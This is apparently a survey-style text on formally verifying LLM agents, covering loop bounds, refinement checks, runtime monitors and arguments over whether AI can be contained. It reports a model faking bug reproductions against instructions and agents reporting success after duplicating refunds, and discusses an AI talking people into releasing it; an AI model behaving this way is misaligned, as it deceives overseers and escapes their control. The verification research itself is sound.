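The 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but we can't conclude that the others are safe, because nobody knows how many failures IAL-Scan missed. In the paper's comparison, IAL-Scan found all 68 failures, but those 68 came from its own reports. Hou and colleagues also examined 239 places flagged only by two other methods, both based on language models, and found seven more failures. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied between runs. In two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates, it discarded 4 of the confirmed failures in one run and 8 in the other, so the candidates it discarded the first time may include real failures too.

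### A calculus with bounded loops

A language for agents can also build the limit into every loop, as Meyer and Ritchie's language did for ordinary programs. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language in which an agent is a function built from model calls, tool calls and bounded loops. The body of a loop with limit $n$ can continue by calling a copy of the loop with limit $n-1$. A loop with limit 0 returns its input unchanged.

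Liu proves that a loop with limit $n$ ends after at most $n$ passes, whatever the model returns. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends, so it doesn't cover loops in which a tool hangs. It also assumes that each pass starts at most one more. An agent that splits its task in two and calls itself on both halves could make $2^n - 1$ passes, which is more than a million for a limit of 20.

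A second theorem bounds the cost by $n$ times the price of the most expensive call. For 20 passes at one cent per call, the bound is 20 cents. This counts one call per pass, but agents usually make a model call and then a tool call, and Liu allows for two calls per pass when testing the bound on such agents. Model calls also tend to cost more as the history grows, so the price of the first call may underestimate the maximum.

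Liu then examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub, which are files that name an agent's model, prompt, tools and limits. By the rules of the calculus, 94.1% were "structurally incomplete", usually because they lacked a tool for ending the run or had no prompt. A project's Python code often supplies what the file leaves out, so the 94.1% is not a failure rate. Liu checked 50 of the errors by hand and found that the missing item was also absent from the code in only 27 of them.

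Of the 483 configurations without a tool for ending the run, 300 relied on the framework to detect completion, and 95 had a limit that would cut the run off. In the other 88, about 11% of all the configurations, the analysis found no stopping mechanism. IAL-Scan's much lower rate comes from different projects and from analyzing Python code, where it counts a framework's default limit as a bound. Liu's count comes from the configuration files.

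### A valid bound can be useless

A loop can have a limit at every level and still run for far too long. Suppose an agent has up to 25 turns and may attempt the work of each turn up to 4 times. Each attempt can start 3 sub-agents, and each sub-agent has 25 turns of its own with one model call per turn. The sub-agents can then make

$$25 \times 4 \times 3 \times 25 = 7{,}500$$

calls. This system always stops if each call does. As a ranking function, we can use the list (turns left, attempts left, sub-agents left, sub-agent turns left) in dictionary order. But at ten seconds and one cent per call, one request could take almost 21 hours and cost $75.

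If the sub-agents can retry and delegate in the same way, a second level raises the total to 2.25 million calls. Without a limit on the depth of delegation, the system may never stop, even though each agent has only 25 turns. The first agent can spend its first turn waiting for a sub-agent, which spends its first turn waiting for another, and so on, so that no agent reaches its second turn.

A single budget for the whole request avoids this. The program starts with, say, 100 calls and subtracts one for every model call or tool attempt, including those made by sub-agents. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that frameworks set default budgets and apply them along the entire repeated path. Each call also needs a time limit, and the agent must not be able to increase its budget, for example by editing its configuration file or scheduling a new run of itself.

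### What a capped run leaves half done

Stopping the loop doesn't stop everything the loop has started. If the support agent runs out of turns while a refund request is waiting for a response, the payment service may still pay the customer. A sub-agent may also keep running in the background unless the program stops it. The program can't always determine whether the last action succeeded, so developers often give each refund request a unique number, which lets the payment service ignore a repeat.

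The program that receives the result also needs a signal that the run was incomplete. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. In Liu's calculus, a loop that runs out of passes returns its current text, which has the same type as a finished answer. If the next program sends that text to the customer, the customer might receive a promise of a refund that the agent never issued.

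A better design reserves some of the budget for finishing. With a limit of 25 turns, the program could offer the support agent only "reply" and "escalate" from turn 23. If the model still returns neither, the program can escalate the case without another model call. It should give the person who takes over a list of completed actions and any whose outcome is unknown.

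## Checking an agent or plan against a reference specification

An agent loop that always stops can still pay a customer twice. To rule that out, we have to compare everything the agent might do with a reference specification.

### Trace inclusion and simulation

The right comparison is refinement, not equivalence, because the shop's specification permits many good behaviours and the agent doesn't need to be capable of all of them.

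*Trace inclusion* is the simplest exact check. It requires $T(A) \subseteq T(S)$, where $T(A)$ is the set of traces the agent can produce and $T(S)$ is the set the specification allows.

*Simulation* is a stricter condition that we can check one step at a time. A simulation is a relation between the states of the agent and the states of the specification. From any linked pair, the specification can match every action the agent takes, and the states they reach are also linked. (In a bisimulation, the agent must also match the specification's actions in the same way.) If a simulation links the two starting states, trace inclusion follows, because the specification can match any of the agent's traces action by action.

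Trace inclusion doesn't always imply simulation. Of the two machines for returned goods discussed earlier, one lets the customer choose a button and the other tosses a coin to decide which button works. They have the same traces, so either could serve as a specification for the other under trace inclusion. But if the coin machine is the specification, it can't simulate the other machine, for the same reason that the two aren't bisimilar.

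Simulation and trace inclusion agree when the specification is deterministic, meaning that each action leads from a given state to at most one next state. Writing specifications this way is worthwhile because checking simulation between finite machines takes polynomial time, while checking trace inclusion in a nondeterministic specification is PSPACE-complete.

A well-known weakness of refinement is that an agent can satisfy a safety specification by doing nothing. It then produces only the empty trace, and any safety specification that allows some run also allows its empty beginning. Doing nothing therefore satisfies the shop's first two rules. The third rule excludes it but still lets the agent immediately escalate every case. If the shop wants the agent to request refunds, it has to add a rule such as "when the lookup shows a valid claim, the run must not end before a refund request".

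### The support agent, step by step

We can write the shop's rules as a deterministic automaton with three working states. X means the agent has broken a rule. E means the run has ended properly, and nothing may follow E.

| Specification state | lookup | refund | timeout | reply or escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U: no lookup yet | L | X | U | E |
| L: looked up, no refund | L | F | L | E |
| F: one refund | F | X | F | E |

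Suppose the developer has written a controller that repeats the last call after every timeout. When a lookup succeeds, the language model chooses the next action. We don't know which action it will choose, so we include all of them.

| Controller state | Possible events |
|---|---|
| 1: ready to look up | lookup → 2 |
| 2: lookup sent | timeout → 1; refund → 3; reply or escalate → 5 |
| 3: refund sent | timeout → 4; reply → 5 |
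| 4: ready to repeat the refund | refund → 3 |
| 5: finished | none |

The product construction, which we used to compare two automata, runs both machines on the same events:

| Pair | Possible events |
|---|---|
| (1, U) | lookup → (2, L) |
| (2, L) | timeout → (1, L); refund → (3, F); reply or escalate → (5, E) |
| (1, L) | lookup → (2, L) |
| (3, F) | timeout → (4, F); reply → (5, E) |
| (4, F) | refund → (3, X) |

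The last row reaches X, so the controller doesn't refine the specification. Retracing the steps gives the counterexample "lookup, refund, timeout, refund". Testing could easily miss it. If one run in a thousand has a timeout on its refund, a thousand test runs have a 37% chance of containing no such timeout.

In the developer's first repair, the controller escalates when a refund times out, so state 4 now has the single event "escalate → 5". The reachable pairs are (1, U), (2, L), (1, L), (3, F), (4, F) and (5, E). None contains X, and this list is a simulation, so the controller never breaks the first two rules and never stops without a reply or an escalation.

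It can still break the third rule by not stopping. The pairs (2, L) and (1, L) form a cycle, which corresponds to repeating "lookup, timeout" forever. We could rule this run out by assuming that the order database always answers eventually, but it is safer to allow three lookups and then escalate. The product then has no cycle, and the longest run has eight events: lookup, timeout, lookup, timeout, lookup, refund, timeout, escalate.

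### What a timeout leaves unknown

The automaton counts refund requests rather than payments, which are what the customer cares about. After a timeout, the request may have got lost, the payment may have gone through but the response got lost, or the payment may still be on its way. Escalating is safe in all three cases but takes an employee's time, so a developer might prefer to check the list of payments and repeat the request only if the refund isn't there.

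*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee that a timed-out request takes effect exactly once unless we know how long a request can stay in progress. A refund request that times out may be lost, or it may still succeed after a long delay. Any method that completes the refund when the request is lost must send a second request at some point. Every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed payment appears. So if the delay is long enough, the method also sends a second request when the first is only delayed, and the customer gets two refunds.

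Li measured how often this happens using a simulated set of services and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When only the response was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, checking first misled them, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an agent's report is poor evidence that it acted only once.

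Waiting before checking helps if the delay has a short, known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

A better remedy is to attach the same unique key to every attempt. Li proves that resending with one key until the service confirms is enough, provided the service carries out each key at most once. For four of the models, simply offering a key on every action had a large effect:

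| What went wrong | Duplicates with the original tools | Duplicates when every action accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| Response lost after the action | 9% | 4% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Among delayed requests, the remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. A program can prevent both errors by managing the keys itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that does this and checks for the intended effect before each retry.

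With keys, the controller can reasonably perform "lookup, refund, timeout, refund", but our automaton rejects that sequence. The specification should then count payments instead of requests. To check it, we would add the payment service to the product as a third machine, and the proof would hold only if the real service handles keys as that machine does.

### What the proof assumed

The proof for the repaired controller doesn't depend on what the language model chooses, because the product includes every choice the controller offers. The shop can therefore replace the model with a new version without repeating the proof. But the proof does depend on other assumptions:

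| Concerns | Assumption | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | It can act only through the controller | It uses a general web tool to call the payment service directly |
| Language model | Each answer names one of the offered actions | The controller receives an answer it can't interpret and has no next step |
| Tools | Every call returns a result or a timeout | A call hangs and the run never ends |
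| Tools | A lookup returns the right customer's order | The agent refunds a stranger's order |
| Outside world | Each complaint starts only one run | A customer opens two chats and gets a refund in each |
| Outside world | Nobody else handles the same refund | An employee has already paid it by phone |
| Outside world | The program doesn't restart halfway | The new run has no record of the first refund |

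Developers can write some of these assumptions down and check them separately. In their Soteria system, He and colleagues give each tool a *contract* with a condition its inputs must meet and a condition its result must meet if they do. A run conforms only if it follows the specification and every call meets its input condition. For example, a contract could require that the order in a refund request belong to the customer in the conversation.

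### Unbounded data

Our automaton also doesn't track order numbers. The shop's rule should require an earlier lookup of the same order for each refund. To enforce this for any number of orders, an automaton would have to record which ones the agent had looked up, and it can't do that with a finite set of states.

Unbounded data often makes verification undecidable, because a program can use a database table as a counter, just as an agent can use a folder of files. Researchers have found this limit in several formalisms for agents and plans. Some of the results concern whether any plan reaches a given goal. Checking whether an agent can reach a bad state is the same problem, with the bad state as the goal.

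| Formalism | Source of undecidability | A restriction that makes it decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Golog, a language for programming robots and agents with logically defined actions | Unlimited objects and expressive tests | Limits on the logic, on what actions change and on how programs use them |
| Data-aware processes, which read and update a database | New values keep arriving from outside | A fixed limit on how many values the database holds in any one state |
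| Hierarchical planning, which breaks tasks into subtasks | Recursive tasks whose steps can interleave | A fixed order for the subtasks of every task |
| Numeric planning, in which actions change and test numbers | Numbers act as counters | Whole numbers with fixed upper and lower limits |

Jens Claßen and colleagues showed in 2014 that verifying Golog programs becomes undecidable again if any one of the three limits is dropped. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved the result for hierarchical planning in the 1990s using context-free grammars. Two recursive tasks can each generate a word from a grammar, and the actions can force the words to match. A plan then exists exactly when the two grammars have a word in common. Whether they do is undecidable, because grammars can encode Post's correspondence problem.

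Limiting the number of objects in any one state is the most useful of these restrictions, because it still allows infinitely many objects over a run. Babak Bagheri Hariri, Diego Calvanese and colleagues proved in 2013 that this limit makes a broad class of temporal properties decidable for data-aware processes. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi proved a similar result for the logic underlying Golog.

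To see why this works, suppose the support agent keeps only one order number in memory at a time. It may handle a million orders in a year, but at each refund the checker only needs to know whether the number in the request equals the one in memory. The checker can therefore replace the million numbers with two labels, "same" and "different", and reuse them when the agent moves on to the next order. If the agent can keep more numbers in memory, up to a fixed limit, the checker needs more labels, but still a finite number. The method requires that the program only compare order numbers for equality and never do arithmetic with them.

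An agent that keeps its whole message history breaks the limit, because the history can contain any number of orders. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a data-aware process has such a limit, so designers usually have to build one in.

Some rules cover an unlimited number of items but need only a fixed amount of memory to check. To check "at most one refund per order, ever", we can pick one arbitrary order, track whether the agent has refunded it and treat all the others as "some other order". If the agent handles every order number in the same way, a proof for the tracked order holds for all of them. Pierre Wolper described this idea, called *data independence*, in 1986.

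### Plans with loops

A plan for an agent may itself contain a loop, such as "while complaints remain, handle one". In 2011, Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues published a termination test for plans in which each step raises or lowers certain quantities, such as the number of complaints left. The plan can only test whether a quantity is zero. The test, called Sieve, repeats three operations:

1. Find the groups of steps that the plan can repeat.
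2. In each group, look for a quantity that some step lowers and no step raises.
3. Delete the steps that lower it, because they can't recur forever within that group.

If no repeatable group remains at the end, the plan terminates.

Suppose an agent works through a folder of complaints with three attempts for each. A failed attempt reduces the attempts left. Closing a complaint reduces the complaints left but resets the attempts left to three. Attempts left can go up or down, so Sieve starts with complaints left, which only goes down, and deletes the step that closes a complaint. Only that step raised the attempts left, so Sieve can now delete the failed attempts too, and no loop remains. In effect, the test has found the lexicographic ranking function (complaints left, attempts left).

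Sieve uses only the direction of each change. If decreases have some minimum size and increases can be of any size, its answer is always correct. When the changes are exact amounts, it can reject a plan that terminates. Suppose one step takes 2 from x and adds 1 to y, and another takes 1 from y and adds 1 to x. Both quantities go up and down, so Sieve finds nothing to delete and rejects the plan, but the plan terminates because $2x + 3y$ falls by 1 at every step. No test can always be right for exact amounts, because it would decide termination for counter machines, which is impossible.

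### Testing an agent from outside

A customer or regulator may have access to an agent but not to its code. *Conformance testing* checks such a black box against a specification by sending it inputs and watching its outputs.

If the black box is deterministic, can be reset and has a known maximum number of states, a finite set of tests can prove that it is equivalent to a finite specification. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow published the standard method in the 1970s. For each state of the specification, the tester sends inputs that should lead to it, then tries every short sequence of further inputs, and finally sends inputs whose outputs distinguish the specification's states from each other. The middle part looks for hidden states. If the specification has $n$ states, the black box has at most $m$ and there are $k$ possible inputs, the method needs at most about

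$$n^2\,k^{\,m-n+1}$$

test sequences. With four states in the specification and five inputs, that is 80 if the black box has no extra states. With ten extra states it is about 781 million.

No testing method can avoid this growth. A faulty agent could use its extra states to track progress through a secret sequence of inputs, behaving correctly until it has received the whole sequence. Each extra state can make the sequence one input longer, which multiplies the number of possible sequences by five. If the number of extra states has no limit, no finite set of tests can rule out every faulty agent.

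A language model's context window has so many possible contents that the limit is far too high to help. Sampling also makes checking harder, because the same input can produce different outputs. But the controller around the model may have only a few states. A developer can test the controller thoroughly by replacing the model with a script that makes each possible choice in turn.

These methods establish equivalence, which is too strict a test when a specification permits several behaviours. In 1996 Jan Tretmans defined conformance to mean that, after any sequence of events the specification allows, the black box produces only outputs that the specification allows next. His definition counts silence as an output, so an agent that does nothing fails wherever the specification requires a response. The tester has to decide how long to wait before treating the agent as silent.

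### What a monitor can detect

A *runtime monitor* checks the agent's actual runs and updates its verdict after each event. For the shop's first two rules, the monitor is the specification automaton. It can also block an action that would lead to X, but it must then escalate the case itself for the run to end properly.

A monitor can give a final verdict only when every possible continuation would agree with it. Otherwise its verdict has to remain "unknown":

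| Rule | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it confirm success before the run is over? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one refund | yes, at the second refund | no |
| The run ends | no | no, only when the run ends |
| Every request eventually gets an answer, in a service that never shuts down | no | no |
| Every request gets an answer within 10 steps | yes | no |

Since termination is a liveness property, a monitor can never report that a run won't terminate. In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed calling a property *monitorable* if every beginning of a run has some continuation that would allow a final verdict. Termination is monitorable, since ending the run settles it, but the only possible verdict is yes. No final verdict is ever possible for the third rule. A developer who needs to detect such failures has to add a deadline, as in the last row.

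Probabilistic requirements cause a similar problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes PCTL, a logic that can express the requirement that a run succeed with probability at least 0.99. No single run can violate this requirement, so checking it takes either a probabilistic model of the agent or statistics from many runs.

A monitor also can't check what is missing from the log. If the log records "refund" without an order number, the monitor can't check whether the agent looked up the same order first. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on recorded attacks from two existing benchmarks. The main finding was that the contents of the log mattered as much as the power of the specification language.

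If the agent writes out its whole plan before acting, a checker can examine all of it instead of waiting for events. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system that checks each generated plan against temporal rules before execution. Such a checker can reject a plan that never reaches a required step, which a monitor could not do while the plan was running.

### Extracting a model from agent code

In the support agent example, we wrote the controller's automaton by hand. For a real agent, someone has to derive it from the code, and a proof about the code then needs two inclusions:

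$$T(\text{code}) \subseteq T(\text{model}) \subseteq T(\text{specification}).$$

The product construction checks the extracted model against the reference specification. If the model leaves out something the code can do, the proof does not cover the real agent.

Extraction is easiest when the code already describes the agent as a graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from four agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Its tool looks for structural faults in the graph and checks each rule by forming the product of the graph with an automaton for that rule. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies. The tool reports the path to this dead end without running the agent.

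The researchers tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural faults in five, including a group of brainstorming agents with no way to finish, and reported that ten had no human approval step. These figures don't show how common such faults are in practice. The tool extracted every step and connection in 27 test cases, but those cases used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. In LangGraph, it identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would classify a step called "manager sign-off" as a model call.

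A passing result is limited in two ways. The tool checks only that every reachable step has some path to an exit, so our controller that repeats lookups forever would pass because it could also leave the loop. The rule itself can also be wrong. The sample rule for approving deployments is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F means "eventually". It requires approval after deployment, so it would accept an agent that deploys before getting approval.

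When the code contains no such graph, a language model can try to write the automaton. Most of this work uses TLA+, a language for describing state machines, and TLC, a program that explores their reachable states. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from 2024 and 2025 on Model-Bench, a benchmark of 400 short Python programs. In the best case, TLC could run and check the generated TLA+ for 66.25% of the programs within three attempts. Even the best language model reproduced, on average, only 49.55% of the states in a reference version that people had corrected. Many errors came from differences between the languages, such as list positions starting at 0 in Python and 1 in TLA+.

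First rewriting the Python code as an explicit state machine raised the best similarity to 68.54%, although fewer of the results ran. Only missing states lower the similarity score, so a TLA+ model with every correct state and many impossible ones would score 100%, even though the impossible states could cause false alarms.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write formal models of real concurrent and distributed systems from their code. The best results were perfect for a simple lock, but for Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, the best score for agreement with recorded runs was 15.38%. Across the benchmark, the generated models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties they should have satisfied and 8.3% of the safety properties.

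A specification can also pass its safety checks by doing nothing. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write TLA+ from English descriptions, with one attempt each. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 16% correct, or 26% when it also received the names the checker required. Of the 30 passing specifications from the three strongest models, nine never left their initial state, and another nine satisfied only a check that their variables held the right type of value.

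Newer agents do much better when they can compare their model with the running code and try again. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks that catch opposite errors. The first, *trace validation*, records runs of the real system and checks that the model allows them. An agent could pass it by writing a model that allows almost anything, so the second check uses TLC to find states that violate known properties of the system. In one case, an agent had made the model fit a recorded run by letting a server overwrite its log unconditionally. TLC then found that a delayed message could erase data the system had committed.

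The method, applied to 48 open-source systems using Claude Opus 4.8, found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking. The first TLA+ model of every system needed repair. On five systems, the final models scored 100% for agreement with recorded runs, compared with 70% when the same language model worked without this process. Checking one system typically cost $57 and took under four hours.

The results depend on the language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 10 of the 62 bugs that Opus 4.8 found in those five systems. It also faked six bug reproductions by putting the running system into an illegal state, which the instructions forbade.

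Specula is much better suited to finding bugs than to proving there are none. When it reports a bug, it normally supplies a test that reproduces the failure in the real code, so a developer can confirm it without trusting the TLA+ model. The system may still be faulty if Specula finds nothing, because trace validation compares the model only with recorded runs.

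## What the undecidability theorems imply about verifying AI systems

Developers can prove useful properties of an agent's controller, but several papers conclude from Turing's and Rice's theorems that nobody can verify an AI system. Others conclude that AI agents can't learn much from each other's source code, or that no safety certificate remains valid once a system rewrites itself. Each argument combines a correct theorem with premises about AI, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

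### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world. They call R containable if some control procedure stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a procedure has to determine whether R harms anyone when it runs on D. To show that no algorithm can do this for every program, they assume that the programming language has an instruction HarmHumans, and they define this program:

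```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans
```

Consider a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then harms people. T can be any Turing machine, and running it can't affect the outside world, so the program harms people if and only if T halts on I. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore decide halting.

The undecidability theorems cover programs in general. To apply them to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its input can include anything a universal machine could run. They also address the objection that verifiers can handle restricted classes of programs. They argue that such restrictions work for train scheduling but not for a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because its input is the state of the world.

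The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in 2021, after the paper had attracted press coverage. The response points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER answers the paper's assumption about universal machines by saying that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Even an AI that surpassed people at every routine task wouldn't need to run them, because the problems we want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

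A system can run arbitrary programs and still have provable properties. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. A kernel runs whatever programs people install, including programs whose halting nobody can decide. A later proof shows that, if the access rules are set up properly, no program can change memory that those rules protect. This proof doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do, because the kernel controls which memory the program can reach. Similarly, if an AI can affect the world only through a controller, a proof about the controller holds for every Turing machine the AI might simulate.

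But a controller can prevent only the harms it can detect. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that suggests an AI confined to answering questions might talk people into releasing it. A controller that passes on the AI's text can't rule this out unless it can tell dangerous text from harmless text.

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires the control procedure not only to stop harmful programs but also to let every harmless program run. Without the second requirement, containment is possible. A controller that allows only programs it can prove harmless never lets a harmful one act, and it blocks HaltHarm unless it can prove that T runs forever. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that even in the best case we must accept some positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful, but all the errors can be false alarms.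 The theorem doesn't establish how many useful systems such a controller would block.

### Building the property in

Melo and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to arbitrary AI systems. They propose that developers build systems from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones. This works well for halting, because any finite stack of layers that each finish in a fixed time also finishes in a fixed time. Other properties are harder to preserve. For example, two support agents that each obey a limit of one refund can make two refunds between them.

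Melo and colleagues also describe a filter in which a judge program examines each output of the AI. If the judge rejects an output, the filter returns a default that the judge accepts, so every output the filter returns passes the judge, whatever the AI computes. They apply this to models that always halt, but with a step limit it works for any program, since the filter can return the default when time runs out. Although Rice's theorem prevents us from recognising which programs have a property, we can often give any program the property by adding a wrapper.

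The judge itself must always halt, and every situation needs an acceptable default action. A support agent can escalate the case, but a car at full speed on a motorway may have no single safe default.

Another of their proposals is much weaker. They suggest giving the AI the utility function

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds every possible reward. They claim that this mathematically guarantees halting. It does so only if the AI really maximises $U$ and stops when continuing no longer pays. Whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers gave it is the very question the paper set out to address. A step counter outside the model needs no such assumption.

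### Where trained networks fit

CSER's reply relies on engineers understanding the particular programs they write, which fits trained networks poorly. A network's developers design its architecture, which guarantees that each pass halts. Training then sets billions of weights to values that score well on the training data, and nobody writes down why those values should also give safe outputs on other inputs. A loop written by a programmer usually has a ranking function that a tool can look for. A network's good behaviour may have no comparably short explanation, or it may have one that nobody knows how to find.

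A trained network is not an arbitrary program in the sense of Rice's theorem. Agarwal (2026) concedes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete in the sense the theorem requires. For those models, the obstacle is the amount of computation that verification takes, since even simple questions about ReLU networks are NP-hard.

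Agarwal also argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and fast when the property must hold for every possible input. Part of the argument rests on a system with one parameter, θ, that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when x lies between those values, so a tester who never tries such an x can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. But a verifier that receives the parameters can compare θ with 0.05, so this example shows a limit only for testers who see just the outputs, such as customers without access to the weights. Access to the weights helps less with a large network, because nobody can read a comparable fact off billions of weights.

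To illustrate the limits in practice, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast verifier that calculates bounds layer by layer certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive at 64% and above. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the network classified only 95% of the points on a test grid correctly, so the property may be false somewhere in the region. An exact answer is also easy to compute, since 32 lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each.

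Yao (2025) gives a different reason for pessimism in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that safe behaviours make up a vanishing fraction of all possible behaviours. Correct sorting programs are also a vanishing fraction of all possible programs, but programmers write them every day because they don't pick programs at random. Training doesn't pick weights at random either, so we can infer little from the fraction alone about how often training produces a safe network.

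### What agents can learn from each other's code

Discussions of how AI agents might bargain with or threaten one another often assume that one agent can predict another's behavior by reading its source code. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary programs, or even reliably determine its own decision rule from its own code. Commenters gave the usual reply that it is possible to prove how particular programs behave, and mentioned languages such as Idris and Coq, which accept only programs that halt.

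That answer is less convincing for agents than for developers, because an agent doesn't choose which programs it encounters, and some may have been written to mislead it. The question is what an agent can achieve without being able to judge every possible opponent.

Researchers have studied this with the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses, the payoffs are:

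| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 each | 0 for the first, 3 for the second |
| First player defects | 3 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so in a single ordinary game two self-interested players both defect and get one point each. The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing.

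In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copies form what Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same program to earlier papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee.

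Rice's theorem does not limit this program, because the program only compares two texts and the theorem covers questions about what programs compute. Relying on the text also makes the cooperation fragile, since adding a comment to one of the copies causes both to defect.

An agent whose choice depends on its opponent's behaviour could simulate the opponent, but two such agents would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues study an agent called FairBot that instead tries to prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

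Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one would expect both searches to fail because each agent's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, himself included, got it wrong at first.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\Box P$ mean "there is a proof of $P$". Under the theorem, if a system (arithmetic or anything stronger) proves $\Box P \to P$, then it also proves $P$. For two FairBots, possibly with different code, let $A$ be "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first".

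1. Each agent cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does, so $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$.
2. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each, so $\Box(A \land B)$ implies both $\Box A$ and $\Box B$.
3. Together these give $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $A \land B$.

So the proofs that both agents are looking for exist. Barasz and colleagues credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev.

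A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore limits the agent to proofs shorter than $k$ characters, so it always halts. Critch also proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Under some technical conditions on the proof system, two such agents cooperate whenever their limits are large enough. Their code and limits can differ, as long as each agent searches further when its opponent's program is longer.

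*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2, because the remaining FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, where defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to search for this second proof in a stronger system that adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for instance, defects against the constant defector only because no proof of that program's cooperation exists. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system would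 prove everything, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

Rice's theorem still limits these agents. Suppose an opponent runs some Turing machine until it halts, and then cooperates. If the machine halts but no proof within FairBot's limit shows this, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and its opponent gets 0. An agent that benefits from others' cooperation is therefore more likely to get it if it is easy to analyse, but few large neural networks are. The other agents also need evidence that the code they read is the code that will run, and no theorem about programs can establish that.

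### Certificates for systems that rewrite themselves

An AI system that improves its own code becomes a program that nobody has verified. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that such a system will remain safe.

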